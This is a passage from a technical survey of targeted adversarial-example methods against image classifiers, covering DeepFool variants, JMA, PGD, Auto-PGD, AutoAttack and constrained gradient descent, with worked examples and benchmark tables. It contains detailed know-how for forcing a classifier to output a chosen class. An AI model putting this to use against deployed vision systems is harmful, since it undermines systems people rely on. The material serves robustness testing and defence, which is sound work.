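The vector w is the direction in which the target class's score rises fastest relative to the source class's, and the fraction sets how far to move along it. For the two-pixel classifier, w is (−10, 10), its squared length is 200 and the gap is 6, so the step is (−0.3, 0.3), which moves the input to (0.5, 0.5). This version computes only two gradients per step, while the original DeepFool computes one for every class, which is several hundred times as many on ImageNet.

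This saving can make the search fail, because the formula ignores every class except the source and target. Suppose the constant logit were 6 instead of 4. The first step would again lead to (0.5, 0.5), where the logits are now 5, 5 and 6, so the network predicts class 3. The source and target logits are equal there, so every later step has zero length and the search never finishes. The correct answer is (0.6, 0.6), at an L2 distance of 0.45. On a real network, curvature or rounding may move the image off such a point, but the formula cannot.

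An earlier targeted version by Gajjar and colleagues (2022) sets a maximum perturbation size and stops searching when the perturbation reaches it. If the procedure gets stuck, their second version restarts it from the altered image. Labib and colleagues describe the success rate of this earlier work as relatively low.

Their targeted version of DeepFool can also continue until the target class reaches a minimum confidence. In one example, the original DeepFool changed a goose into an albatross with 48.57% confidence, while goose still had 48.51%. The targeted version changed the same picture into a mongoose with 95.10% confidence, using about seven times as much change by the paper's measure. However, each extra step is as long as the estimated distance to the boundary, so on a linear classifier every step beyond the boundary doubles the distance from it. The result can therefore overshoot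 the requested confidence by a wide margin, in which case a smaller change would have been enough.

### JMA: taking every rival into account

*JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also uses a linear estimate, but one that includes all the classes. The method estimates how much the pixels would have to change to produce each change in the model's internal representation of the image, which in the experiments is the logits.

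The calculation uses the Jacobian J, a table with one row per logit and one column per pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which that logit changes with that pixel. A small perturbation δ changes the logits by about Jδ. If d is the change wanted in the logits, the smallest perturbation that produces it, and the square of its size, are:

δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d and ‖δ‖₂² = dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d

The second formula measures the required pixel change, which can differ greatly between two equally large changes in the logits. If logit 1 responded to its pixel twice as strongly as logit 2 does, the smallest pixel change that closes a gap between them would lower logit 1 by four times as much as it raises logit 2.

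JMA then looks for the d that takes the least effort among all those that put the target ahead of every rival. This turns out to be a standard least-squares problem with one unknown λᵢ for each rival class i, none of which may be negative. The perturbation is:

δ = Σ λᵢ (∇z_t − ∇zᵢ)

Each term pushes the target past one rival, and rivals that are no obstacle get a λ of zero. On the two-pixel classifier, λ is 0.03 for class 1 and zero for class 3, which gives (0.5, 0.5). If the constant is 6, both are 0.02 and the result is (0.6, 0.6), the correct answer that targeted DeepFool misses. (The inverse in the earlier formulas does not exist for this classifier, because its third logit never changes, but the least-squares problem does not need it.)

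If the network were linear, one step would be enough. When the full step does not reach the target class on a real network, JMA takes a short step in the same direction and recalculates J. Once the image reaches the target class, JMA uses binary search to move it as far back towards the source image as possible while keeping it in that class.

Tondi and colleagues compared JMA with Carlini and Wagner's search on 200 traffic sign images with random target classes. They averaged the distortion over successful attempts only.

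| Search and setting | Success rate | Distortion | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMA, smallest steps | 81% | 0.00016 | 7 seconds |
| JMA, largest steps | 98% | 0.00043 | 2.5 seconds |
| Carlini and Wagner, 5 values of c, up to 100 steps each | 19% | 0.000022 | 45 seconds |
| Carlini and Wagner, 10 values of c, up to 5,000 steps each | 82% | 0.000079 | 31 minutes |

JMA was about 250 times as fast as the older search at nearly the same success rate, but its distortion score was twice as high. The paper calls this score a mean square error but gives the formula for its square root, so JMA's perturbations were either 1.4 or 2 times as large in L2, depending on which is correct. The "nearly optimal" in the title refers to the linear version of the problem. For classifiers that give each image one label, JMA reaches the target quickly but is not the best way to find the smallest change.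 The researchers attribute the difference in distortion to JMA's tendency to alter all the logits, while the older search concentrates on raising the target logit.

Carlini and Wagner's search never failed in their own tests, but here it failed on 18% of images even at its most thorough setting. This may be partly because it ran for at most a quarter as many steps as in the original comparison of losses. A failure rate for this method therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many weights and steps the search used.

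JMA can also fail because it assumes that the rows of J are independent, meaning that no logit's response to the pixels is a combination of the others' responses. After many repetitions this is occasionally untrue, and the method then finds no perturbation. It also gets slower as the number of classes grows. On a network with 2,000 ImageNet classes, it succeeded in at least 99% of attempts but took between 160 and 446 seconds per image. Its main advantage is with classifiers that give an image several labels at once, where it changed ten of an image's 20 labels as requested in nearly 90% of attempts.

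### Faster searches and the best methods since 2025

Much of the computation in Carlini and Wagner's method comes from repeating the search for each value of c. Later methods adjust the balance between distance and loss during a single run. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduced DDN, which uses the gradient only for the direction of the perturbation and sets its size separately, reducing it to find the smallest that works. On handwritten digits, with any wrong class accepted, DDN's perturbations after 100 steps were within 5% of the L2 size that Carlini and Wagner's search reached after 54,007 steps. When the target was the least likely class, Carlini and Wagner's search succeeded much less often if limited to 100 steps.

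*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) extended this approach to other norms with a method called FMN, which tightens its distance limit after a success and loosens it after a failure. ALMA, from *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), keeps a penalty like Carlini and Wagner's but updates its weight as it goes. For L0, *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the pixel count with a smooth approximation:

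Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 of a pixel and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. Because the total now varies smoothly, a search can follow its gradient instead of eliminating pixels one by one.

The most thorough recent comparison is by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They ran seven minimum-change methods on 30 classifiers built to resist perturbations, using 1,000 images for each combination of classifier and norm. They then looked for the mix of methods that found the smallest changes for a given number of queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. This is how the best mixes divided 12,000 queries per image:

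| Norm | Division of the queries |
|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 |
| L2 | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000; APGDmin 2,900 |
| L-infinity | APGDmin 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 |

PDGD and PDPGD are related methods that update the perturbation and the penalty weight together. APGDmin, from the same paper, adapts a fixed-limit search by changing the limit for each image during the search. Carlini and Wagner's most thorough search has 200,000 steps, which would take about 400,000 queries.

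The mixes also worked well on 13 classifiers that the researchers had not used to choose them. They scored at least 98% in each of these three norms, where 100% means matching the best result from all the methods at full length. DDN received no queries, although *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) had ranked it first for L2. The selection favours methods that improve on what the others in the mix have already found, so leaving DDN out does not show that it is weak.

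These results are only indirect evidence about targeted examples, because Scionis and colleagues accepted any wrong class as a success, even in the searches they aimed at the nine most probable wrong classes. They also did not test JMA or Carlini and Wagner's method. But all seven methods can search for a chosen class, so a tester can run the leading ones for the relevant norm, count only images that reach the target, and keep the smallest perturbation for each source image. Different methods often do best on different images, so this usually gives a closer estimate of the minimum than any single method does.

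## Searching within a fixed limit on the change

When a tester fixes the limit ε in advance, the search does not have to keep the perturbation as small as possible. It can use the whole allowance, and the aim is to push the image as far towards the target class as the limit permits. For a source image x and a target class t, the problem becomes:

minimise loss(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

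The loss is usually cross-entropy, and most of this work measures the change in L-infinity.

The two-pixel classifier, with logits 10x₁, 10x₂ and 4 and the source image (0.8, 0.2), has a simple solution. Darkening pixel 1 and brightening pixel 2 both help class 2, so the best image moves each pixel by the full ε:

| Limit ε | Best image | Logits | Margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.55, 0.45) | 5.5, 4.5, 4 | −1 | 0.23 |
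| 0.30 | (0.50, 0.50) | 5, 5, 4 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.35 | (0.45, 0.55) | 4.5, 5.5, 4 | 1 | 0.63 |

At 0.25 no allowed image reaches the target class, at 0.30 the target ties for first place, and at 0.35 it wins.

### One signed step

The cheapest method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the loss:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇loss(x, t))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so a pixel value with a weak effect moves as far as one with a strong effect. This is the right choice under an L-infinity limit, which caps the change to each value separately. If the loss were linear, no other perturbation within the limit would lower it more.

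Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the untargeted version in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method, which raises the loss of the correct class. On the two-pixel classifier, the targeted version gives the exact answers in the table because the gradient has the same signs everywhere.

On a real network, the gradient's signs change as the image changes, so one step rarely reaches a chosen class. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images. One targeted step succeeded less than 3% of the time in every setting, and a larger ε lowered the rate further, probably because the first gradient is inaccurate far from the original image. Ten smaller steps worked very well on all 18 classifiers. Carlini and Wagner saw a similar difference on smaller images. With random targets, one step succeeded on 42% of handwritten digits and 51% of CIFAR-10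 images, while repeated steps always succeeded.

### Repeating the step

The iterated method takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

x₀ = x, and xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ − α · sign(∇loss(xₙ, t)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip replaces any pixel value outside the allowed range with the nearest allowed value. An allowed value is between 0 and 1 and within ε of that pixel's value in the source image. With ε = 0.25, for example, pixel 1 of the two-pixel image can range from 0.55 to 1, and pixel 2 from 0 to 0.45.

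With ε = 0.35 and α = 0.1, the search moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.3), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5). The fourth step would lead to (0.4, 0.6), which is outside the limit, so clipping moves the point to (0.45, 0.55). Every later step ends at the same point.

*Confusing Deep Convolution Networks by Relabelling* (Robinson and Graham, 2015) was an early paper to use signed steps on ImageNet. Robinson and Graham first followed the raw gradient, but it was much larger in a few small areas than elsewhere, and the search left visible blemishes there unless they tuned it carefully. Taking the sign of the gradient spread the change over the whole image.

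They then took ten images from each of the 1,000 classes and tried to get each image classified as each of the other 999 classes, for nearly ten million attempts. They counted an attempt as successful only if the root-mean-square change stayed below 0.01, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, assigned the target class for 98.7% of the class pairs. The cap limited the average change across the image, so the experiment did not test a modern L-infinity limit, which caps the largest change to any pixel value.

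Robinson and Graham also tested whether the repetition was necessary. Moving the same total distance along the first gradient often produced a wrong class, but not the target. Cropping, shifting or mirroring the relabelled images restored the correct label.

A year later, Kurakin and colleagues used the iterated method with the least likely class as the target. Their step size was 1/255. With the limit ε measured in units of 1/255, they took either ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller. That gives 10 steps at a limit of 8/255 and 20 at 16/255, a few more than needed to reach the edge of the allowed range.

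Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) showed in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that a one-step test can be very misleading. They trained one Inception v3 network normally and another partly on one-step adversarial examples, then ran both searches on each network with the least likely class as the target. The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly.

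| Network | Search | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | One step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Normal | Repeated steps | 23.3% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Trained on one-step examples | One step | 73.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Trained on one-step examples | Repeated steps | 29.1% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Judged by one-step examples, the second network had almost solved the problem, since it classified 77.6% of unaltered images correctly. Repeated steps defeated it nearly as easily as the normal network. (The figures count any wrong answer against the network, so they do not measure how often the searches reached the target.)

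### Projected gradient descent

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues described the iterated method as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to minimise a function over a restricted set. After each step, PGD projects the result onto the set, which means moving it to the nearest point in the set. They also started each search from a random point within the limit instead of from the source image.

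The same procedure works for other norms. In *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) write the step as the direction of length one, in the chosen norm, that changes the loss fastest. This is the sign of the gradient in L-infinity and the gradient divided by its length in L2. In L2, projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. Clipping the pixels to between 0 and 1 afterwards cannot push the image back over the limit, because the source image is already in that range and clipping only moves pixels closer to the source image's values.

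To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran untargeted PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The searches ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. The team conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will also withstand any other search that relies only on gradients.

That conjecture was too strong. This experiment varied the starting points but kept the same loss and method of taking steps. Later searches that changed either one found many examples that ordinary PGD had missed.

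### Step size, number of steps and restarts

The step size and the number of steps together determine how far the search can go. On the two-pixel classifier, five steps of 0.05 cover only 0.25, so the search fails at ε = 0.35 even though a solution exists. If the steps are too large, the search can keep overshooting the best change. For example, if the best change to a pixel value is 0.013 and the step size is 0.01, the search may alternate between 0.01 and 0.02 forever.

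In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) found that iterated methods are highly sensitive to step size. They proposed drawing the step size at random, which gave better results than ordinary PGD without extra computation. A common fixed step size is a quarter of the limit on the change. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses this step size with 20 steps and three random restarts, and keeps the worst result for each image.

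Extra steps and restarts often add little, but not always. Researchers usually measure their effect by robust accuracy, the percentage of images that a model still classifies correctly after the search. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing the steps to 100 lowered a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then added 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. That test used only 1,000 images, so sampling error could account for part of the drop. For *MemLoss* (2025), another CIFAR-10 defence, going beyond 40 steps or adding restarts made almost no difference.

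The search should test the image after every step, because the image may reach the target class and then leave it again. Some widely used software does not do this. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return the last image, even when an earlier one was better.

### Auto-PGD

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, so the tester sets only the total number of steps. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and halves the step size when progress slows.

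The method reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the reviews become more frequent as the search narrows. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these is true:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss;
- the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

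After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best image found so far. Each update also includes a quarter of the previous move, which steadies the large early steps.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 defended models. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD found more adversarial examples than the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was modest, with robust accuracy at 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the strongest fixed-step version. The main practical advantage of Auto-PGD is that it performs well without tuning, while the best fixed step size varies from model to model.

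### Aiming at several classes in turn

AutoAttack, from the same paper, combines four searches and counts an image as broken if any of them makes the model give a wrong answer. One of the four is a targeted form of Auto-PGD. It takes the nine wrong classes with the highest logits for the source image and runs a separate search of 100 steps towards each. Its loss is based on this ratio, which the search tries to increase:

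(z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Here z_t is the logit of the target class, z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so larger logits alone do not weaken the search.

Except on handwritten digits, aiming at particular classes was usually a better way to find any wrong answer than an untargeted search. The targeted version gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons, mostly by 1 to 4 points and once by 12.5. Part of this gain may come from extra computation, since the targeted version ran nine searches per image and the untargeted one ran five. On handwritten digits, the untargeted version usually did better.

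The measured robust accuracy of one defended CIFAR-10 model depended heavily on the choice of search. It was 64.4% against untargeted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 49.0% with the untargeted ratio loss, and 37.3% with the targeted ratio loss. All three searches relied only on gradients, which is hard to reconcile with the 2017 conjecture.

AutoAttack counts any wrong class as a success, even when a search aimed at "truck" ends at "frog", so its score is not a targeted success rate. Its nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet. The numerator of the ratio also compares the target only with the correct class, so a third class can still score highest. A tester who needs a particular class can use the same search, but has to aim it at that class and count only the images that the classifier assigns to it.

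### Constrained Gradient Descent

Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, designed a search specifically for targeted examples. They noticed that the Carlini and Wagner loss, which compares the target's logit with that of its highest rival, can make a search cycle between rival classes. Lowering the top rival's logit may raise another class's logit until that class becomes the top rival, and lowering the new rival's logit brings back the first. They ran Auto-PGD with this loss on 512 CIFAR-10 images at many limits. For 226 of the images on one defended model and 265 on another, there was a limit at which the model's answer switched to the same class at least ten times.

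Their replacement, the minimal difference loss, adds up the lead of every class that is ahead of the target:

Σᵢ max(zᵢ − z_t, 0)

The full formula also adds a tiny constant to each difference so the search does not stop at a tie. Suppose the target's logit is 2 and its rivals have logits of 5, 4.8 and 1. The Carlini and Wagner loss is 3, and its gradient acts only on the logits of the first rival and the target. The new loss is 3 + 2.8 = 5.8, so the search lowers the first two rivals' logits together and does not act on the third, which is already below the target's.

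Constrained Gradient Descent (CGD) also changes how the search enforces the limit. PGD computes each step without considering the limit and then clips the result, which can undo much of the progress. CGD lets pixel values stray outside the allowed range during the search and adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared overshoots. As the search goes on, it allows less overshoot and gives the penalty more weight. Except in the first step, it also uses the size of each gradient entry as well as its sign.

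After every step, all the methods in the comparison copied the image, rounded the copy's pixel values to multiples of 1/255, clipped it to the limit and checked whether the model assigned it the target class. If so, the search stopped. Otherwise, it continued from the unrounded image. This check rules out examples that would stop working once rounded.

#### How they tested it

The tests used adversarially trained models, which are classifiers trained on perturbed images so that they resist such perturbations. Every method had 100 steps, and all methods used the same randomly chosen target classes for each image.

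| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 7 | 2 |
| Images | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Targets per image | 1 | 5 |
| Random starts per target | 20 | 5 |
| Limits | 8/255 and 16/255 | 4/255 for one model, 8/255 for the other |

With the new loss, Auto-PGD found on average 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples than with the older losses, depending on the dataset and model. Full CGD found another 0.3% to 1.3% and took 11% to 19% less time. The new loss therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and a tester can use it by changing one line in an existing search.

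These percentages are relative to the number of examples the older search found, not percentage points of success rate. If the older search succeeded on 2,000 of 10,000 images, finding 5% more would mean 100 extra images, or one point. The comparison slightly favours CGD, because the researchers tuned its tolerance for overshoot separately for each model but ran Auto-PGD with its standard settings. CGD's lead over Auto-PGD with the same loss was statistically significant in 11 of 16 tests.

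Each method succeeded on some images where all the others failed, and the same method found slightly different sets of examples from different random starting points. Combining the successes of several methods therefore helps, as it does in searches for the smallest change.

### When to fix the limit and when to look for the smallest change

Searching within a fixed limit is useful for testing robustness to changes of a given size, such as checking whether a model trained to resist changes of 8/255 does so. It is also useful for adversarial training, which requires huge numbers of examples quickly, and for any test in which the target class must win by a clear margin. On the two-pixel classifier with ε = 0.35, a fixed-limit search continues to a confidence of 0.63 in the target class, while a smallest-change search stops at the boundary, where the confidence is 0.42.

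Looking for the smallest change is better when there is no natural limit, or when every model would pass or every model would fail at the usual one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared large numbers of ordinary classifiers, and AutoAttack reduced nearly all the undefended ones to below 10% accuracy. Because this left little to compare, the paper used simpler one-step and PGD searches instead. These spread the scores out, but a model may score well only because the search was weak. Using a smaller limit or measuring the smallest change would separate the models without that ambiguity.

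A fixed-limit search can also find the smallest change if the tester repeats it with different limits. On the two-pixel classifier, the search succeeds at 0.35 and fails at 0.25, so the smallest change lies between those limits, and repeatedly halving the interval gives values closer and closer to 0.30. Cinà and colleagues used this approach to compare both kinds of search on untargeted examples, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A score of 100 means that a method matched, on every image, the smallest change found by any method. Auto-PGD aimed at several classes ranked first in L-infinity, with scores of 97.6 on CIFAR-10 and 99.2 on ImageNet. The one-step method scored about 63 on CIFAR-10.

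The software also made a large difference. On ImageNet in L-infinity, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39, while another library's version scored 97. The original used cross-entropy by default, and the other library used the ratio loss.

### Defaults in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack remains the usual choice for the main robust accuracy figure reported for a defended model. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic checks and variety of searches. When Croce and Hein introduced it, they measured lower robust accuracy than had been published for 48 of 49 defended models, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. Researchers with limited computing power sometimes run a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and left out one of the four searches,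 and reports accuracies about 0.5% higher than the standard version. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) treats the one-step method only as a minimum test, because failing it proves that a model is weak but passing it is little evidence that the model is robust.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, recommend starting with plain PGD instead, with a step size of ε/4 and up to 1,000 steps. They add a check that stops the search when it returns to an image it has already visited. Because the step size is fixed and the search has no memory of earlier moves, it would repeat the same loop forever, so stopping there misses no adversarial examples. The check saved about 90% of the steps on four of five ImageNet models, but almost none on two of the four CIFAR-100 models. When the search succeeded,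 it typically needed only two or three steps.

Doldo and colleagues also report that fixed steps beat Auto-PGD on five of seven CIFAR models, sometimes by more than 10 points. This contradicts Cinà and colleagues, who found that none of the top-ranked methods used a fixed step size. Croce and Hein tested one of the seven models at the same limit, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced its robust accuracy to 61.7%. In Doldo and colleagues' tests, Auto-PGD reduced it only to 69.4%, while fixed steps reduced it to 62.0%. The large gaps may therefore come from how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD. Their case for plain PGD as a fast first pass does not depend on this comparison.

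Frank-Wolfe methods need no projection because each step moves part of the way towards an extreme point of the allowed set, and so never leaves it. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), the plain version reduced accuracy more than PGD did on all three types of model. The study covered only two datasets and did not test Auto-PGD, so it is too early to treat the plain version as a new default.

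| Recommended or used by | Step size | Steps | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MemLoss* | 0.01, about ε/3 at 8/255 | 40 | 5 |
| Doldo and colleagues | ε/4 | up to 1,000 | 1 |
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | ε/4 | 20 | 3 |
| Croce and Hein, targeted part of AutoAttack | 2ε, halved when progress slows | 100 | 1 for each of 9 classes |

Nearly all this advice comes from untargeted tests, which accept any wrong class. Reaching a chosen class takes a longer search, so two or three steps will seldom be enough, and a run that seems long enough in an untargeted test may be too short. The best supported starting point for a targeted search is still the 2022 combination of Auto-PGD with the minimal difference loss, 100 steps and several random starts. Plain PGD with the repetition check can run first to handle the easy images with little computation.

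## How the loss function drives or stalls the search

The choice of loss affects both the direction and the size of the gradient at each step of the search. Cross-entropy loss, the logit loss and the margin loss all fall as the target logit rises. They differ most once the target class has the highest logit. From then on, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits keeps shrinking, that of the margin loss becomes zero when the margin reaches κ, and that of the logit loss stays constant.

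### The gradient of each loss

Let p be the target's confidence and z_t its logit. Cross-entropy loss is −log p, and inserting the softmax formula splits it into two terms:

−log p = −z_t + log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_t is −1, and that of the second is exp(z_t) divided by the sum, which is p. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target logit is therefore p − 1. The gradient with respect to the logit of a rival class i is pᵢ, so the search also lowers each rival's logit in proportion to that rival's probability.

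The logit loss is −z_t, so its gradient is always −1 with respect to the target logit and 0 with respect to every other logit. The margin loss, which is Carlini and Wagner's f with its floor at −κ, has a gradient of −1 for the target logit and +1 for the highest other logit until the target logit leads by κ. After that, both gradients are zero.

The table gives the gradient with respect to the target logit for a classifier with two classes, with κ set to 4.

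| Confidence p | Margin | Cross-entropy loss | Logit loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.2 | −0.9 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | −0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | −0.001 | −1 | 0 |

To get the gradient for the pixels, the search multiplies each of these numbers by the rate at which that logit changes with each pixel, then adds the results. For cross-entropy this gives a sum over the rivals:

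∇loss = Σ pᵢ (∇zᵢ − ∇z_t)

On the two-pixel classifier, with logits 10x₁, 10x₂ and 4, the gradient at the source image (0.8, 0.2) is (9.8, −10.0) for cross-entropy and (10, −10) for the margin loss. A step against either gradient darkens pixel 1 and brightens pixel 2. The gradient of the logit loss is (0, −10), so the search changes only pixel 2, which must reach 0.8 before the target ties for first place. This takes an L2 change of 0.6, compared with 0.42 when both pixels change equally. At (0.4, 0.8), where the target's confidence is 0.96, the cross-entropy gradient has shrunk to (0.18, −0.35), while the logit loss gradient is still (0, −10).

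### Three stages of a search

*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) divides a targeted search into three stages according to the model's confidence. Normally, the model's confidence in the correct class is at least 0.9 in the first stage, no class reaches 0.9 in the second, and the target class reaches it in the third.

| Model's state | Cross-entropy loss | Logit loss | Margin loss |
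|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in another class | Raises the target and lowers that class, at nearly full strength | Raises the target only | Raises the target and lowers that class |
| Confident in no class | Raises the target and lowers all rivals by probability, with less strength as p rises | Raises the target only | Raises the target and lowers the highest rival |
| Confident in the target | Fades towards zero | Raises the target at full strength | Full strength until the margin reaches κ, then zero |

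The paper proves the entries in the cross-entropy column as limits. The gradient approaches ∇z_r − ∇z_t as the probability of another class r approaches 1, and it approaches zero as the probability of the target t approaches 1. The line at a target probability of 0.9 is a convention, because the gradient shrinks gradually and a tenth of the original push on the target logit remains at that point.

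In a small demonstration, researchers used a network with 50 hidden units to classify points in a plane into an outer ring and an inner ring. They measured the gradient for moving a point from the outer ring to the inner one. The cross-entropy gradient vanished inside the target region, but the logit loss gave a gradient everywhere. Taking the sign of the cross-entropy gradient enlarged the area where a search could still move, but in a patch in the middle the computed gradient was exactly zero and so had no sign.

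### Which loss reaches the target class first

Ozbulak and colleagues then compared the losses on 1,000 ImageNet images, with full access to a ResNet-50. They ran each search for 250 steps and recorded the step at which the model first classified the image as the target class. In one experiment, they multiplied every gradient by 0.0005 before adding it to the image. In the other, they rescaled every step so that the absolute changes to all pixel values added up to 5. The table gives the average number of steps needed to reach the target class, with the standard deviation across images.

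| Loss | Equal perturbation per step | Equal multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55 ± 28 | 114 ± 71 |
| Logit loss | 80 ± 47 | 134 ± 72 |
| Margin loss, κ = 20 | 95 ± 52 | 126 ± 73 |
| Cross-entropy, sign of the gradient | 116 ± 52 | 80 ± 37 |

Signed cross-entropy comes first with an equal multiplier and last with equal perturbation. The reason is that taking the sign enlarges all the small gradient entries, which makes the whole step much larger. Suppose an image has three pixels and the gradient's entries have sizes 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the loss is linear, these are the results:

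| Step | Size of the change to each pixel | Total change | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Signed, same multiplier | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Signed, same total change | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

The signed step gets further only because it changes the image three times as much. With the same total change, it is half as effective, because two-thirds of that change goes to pixels that hardly matter.

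Measuring a perturbation by the sum of its absolute pixel changes favours a search that concentrates on a few sensitive pixels. Under an L-infinity limit, signed steps are still better. In the three-pixel example, if no pixel can change by more than 0.8, the signed step lowers the loss by 0.8 and the unsigned step lowers it by 0.66. The paper reports that signed cross-entropy produced much smaller L-infinity perturbations than the other losses.

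Cross-entropy needed 25 fewer steps than the logit loss, which fits the theory well because cross-entropy lowers the original class's logit while raising the target's. It also needed the smallest total L2 change of the four losses. The margin loss fits the theory less well. Its gradient is almost the same as cross-entropy's while the model is confident in another class, so it should start about as fast, but it needed 95 steps. In this experiment the researchers adjusted the weights of its two parts separately to hold the margin at 20, which may have slowed it down.

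The losses hardly differ in computing time. At equal perturbation, 250 steps took between 5.6 and 5.8 seconds with every loss, and the margin loss was about 3% slower than the fastest. Changing the loss in Carlini and Wagner's method would therefore save very little time.

### After the target class takes the lead

The step counts stop when the target class first scores highest, before the fading cross-entropy gradient has much effect. Many searches run much longer, especially when the tester wants the example to work on another model. Wang and colleagues use 10 steps for untargeted transfer tests and 300 for targeted ones.

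Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, tracked 50 examples made on ResNet-50 over 300 steps and measured the average gap between the target logit and the 20 highest non-target logits. With cross-entropy, the gap grew quickly in the first few steps, then levelled off at around 10 as later steps lowered the leading logits together. With the logit loss, the target logit and the gap kept rising to the end, although several non-target logits also rose considerably. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar contrast on 100 images. The cross-entropy loss soon approached zero, while the logit loss kept falling and its gradients stayed relatively large.

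There is similar evidence from model inversion, a related task that uses a trained classifier to reconstruct images typical of a class. In *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023), the target logit rose steadily with a margin loss but levelled off with cross-entropy.

A gradient that has become too small, the usual explanation for this stall, cannot fully explain it. Both Weng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used signed steps in their searches, and the sign function discards the gradient's size. A signed step is as long at p = 0.999 as at p = 0.1, unless the computer has rounded the gradient to zero.

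The sign function does keep part of the gradient's direction, and the losses differ in direction too. Dividing the cross-entropy gradient by 1 − p removes the fading and leaves:

Σ wᵢ∇zᵢ − ∇z_t, where wᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − p)

The weights wᵢ add up to one and go mostly to the rivals closest to the target. Cross-entropy therefore puts as much weight on lowering the rivals' logits as on raising the target's, even late in the search. If the target and its closest rival are both dog breeds, many changes that raise the target's logit also raise the rival's, and the two increases largely cancel out in the loss.

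In transfer tests by Zhao and colleagues, the margin loss did worse than the logit loss at every κ they tried. They argue that lowering the other classes' logits may interfere with raising the target logit. The margin loss also improved slowly and at first did worse than even cross-entropy. Raising κ helped up to a point and then made the results worse, so the floor at −κ was not the margin loss's only problem.

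### Poincaré distance and the triplet loss

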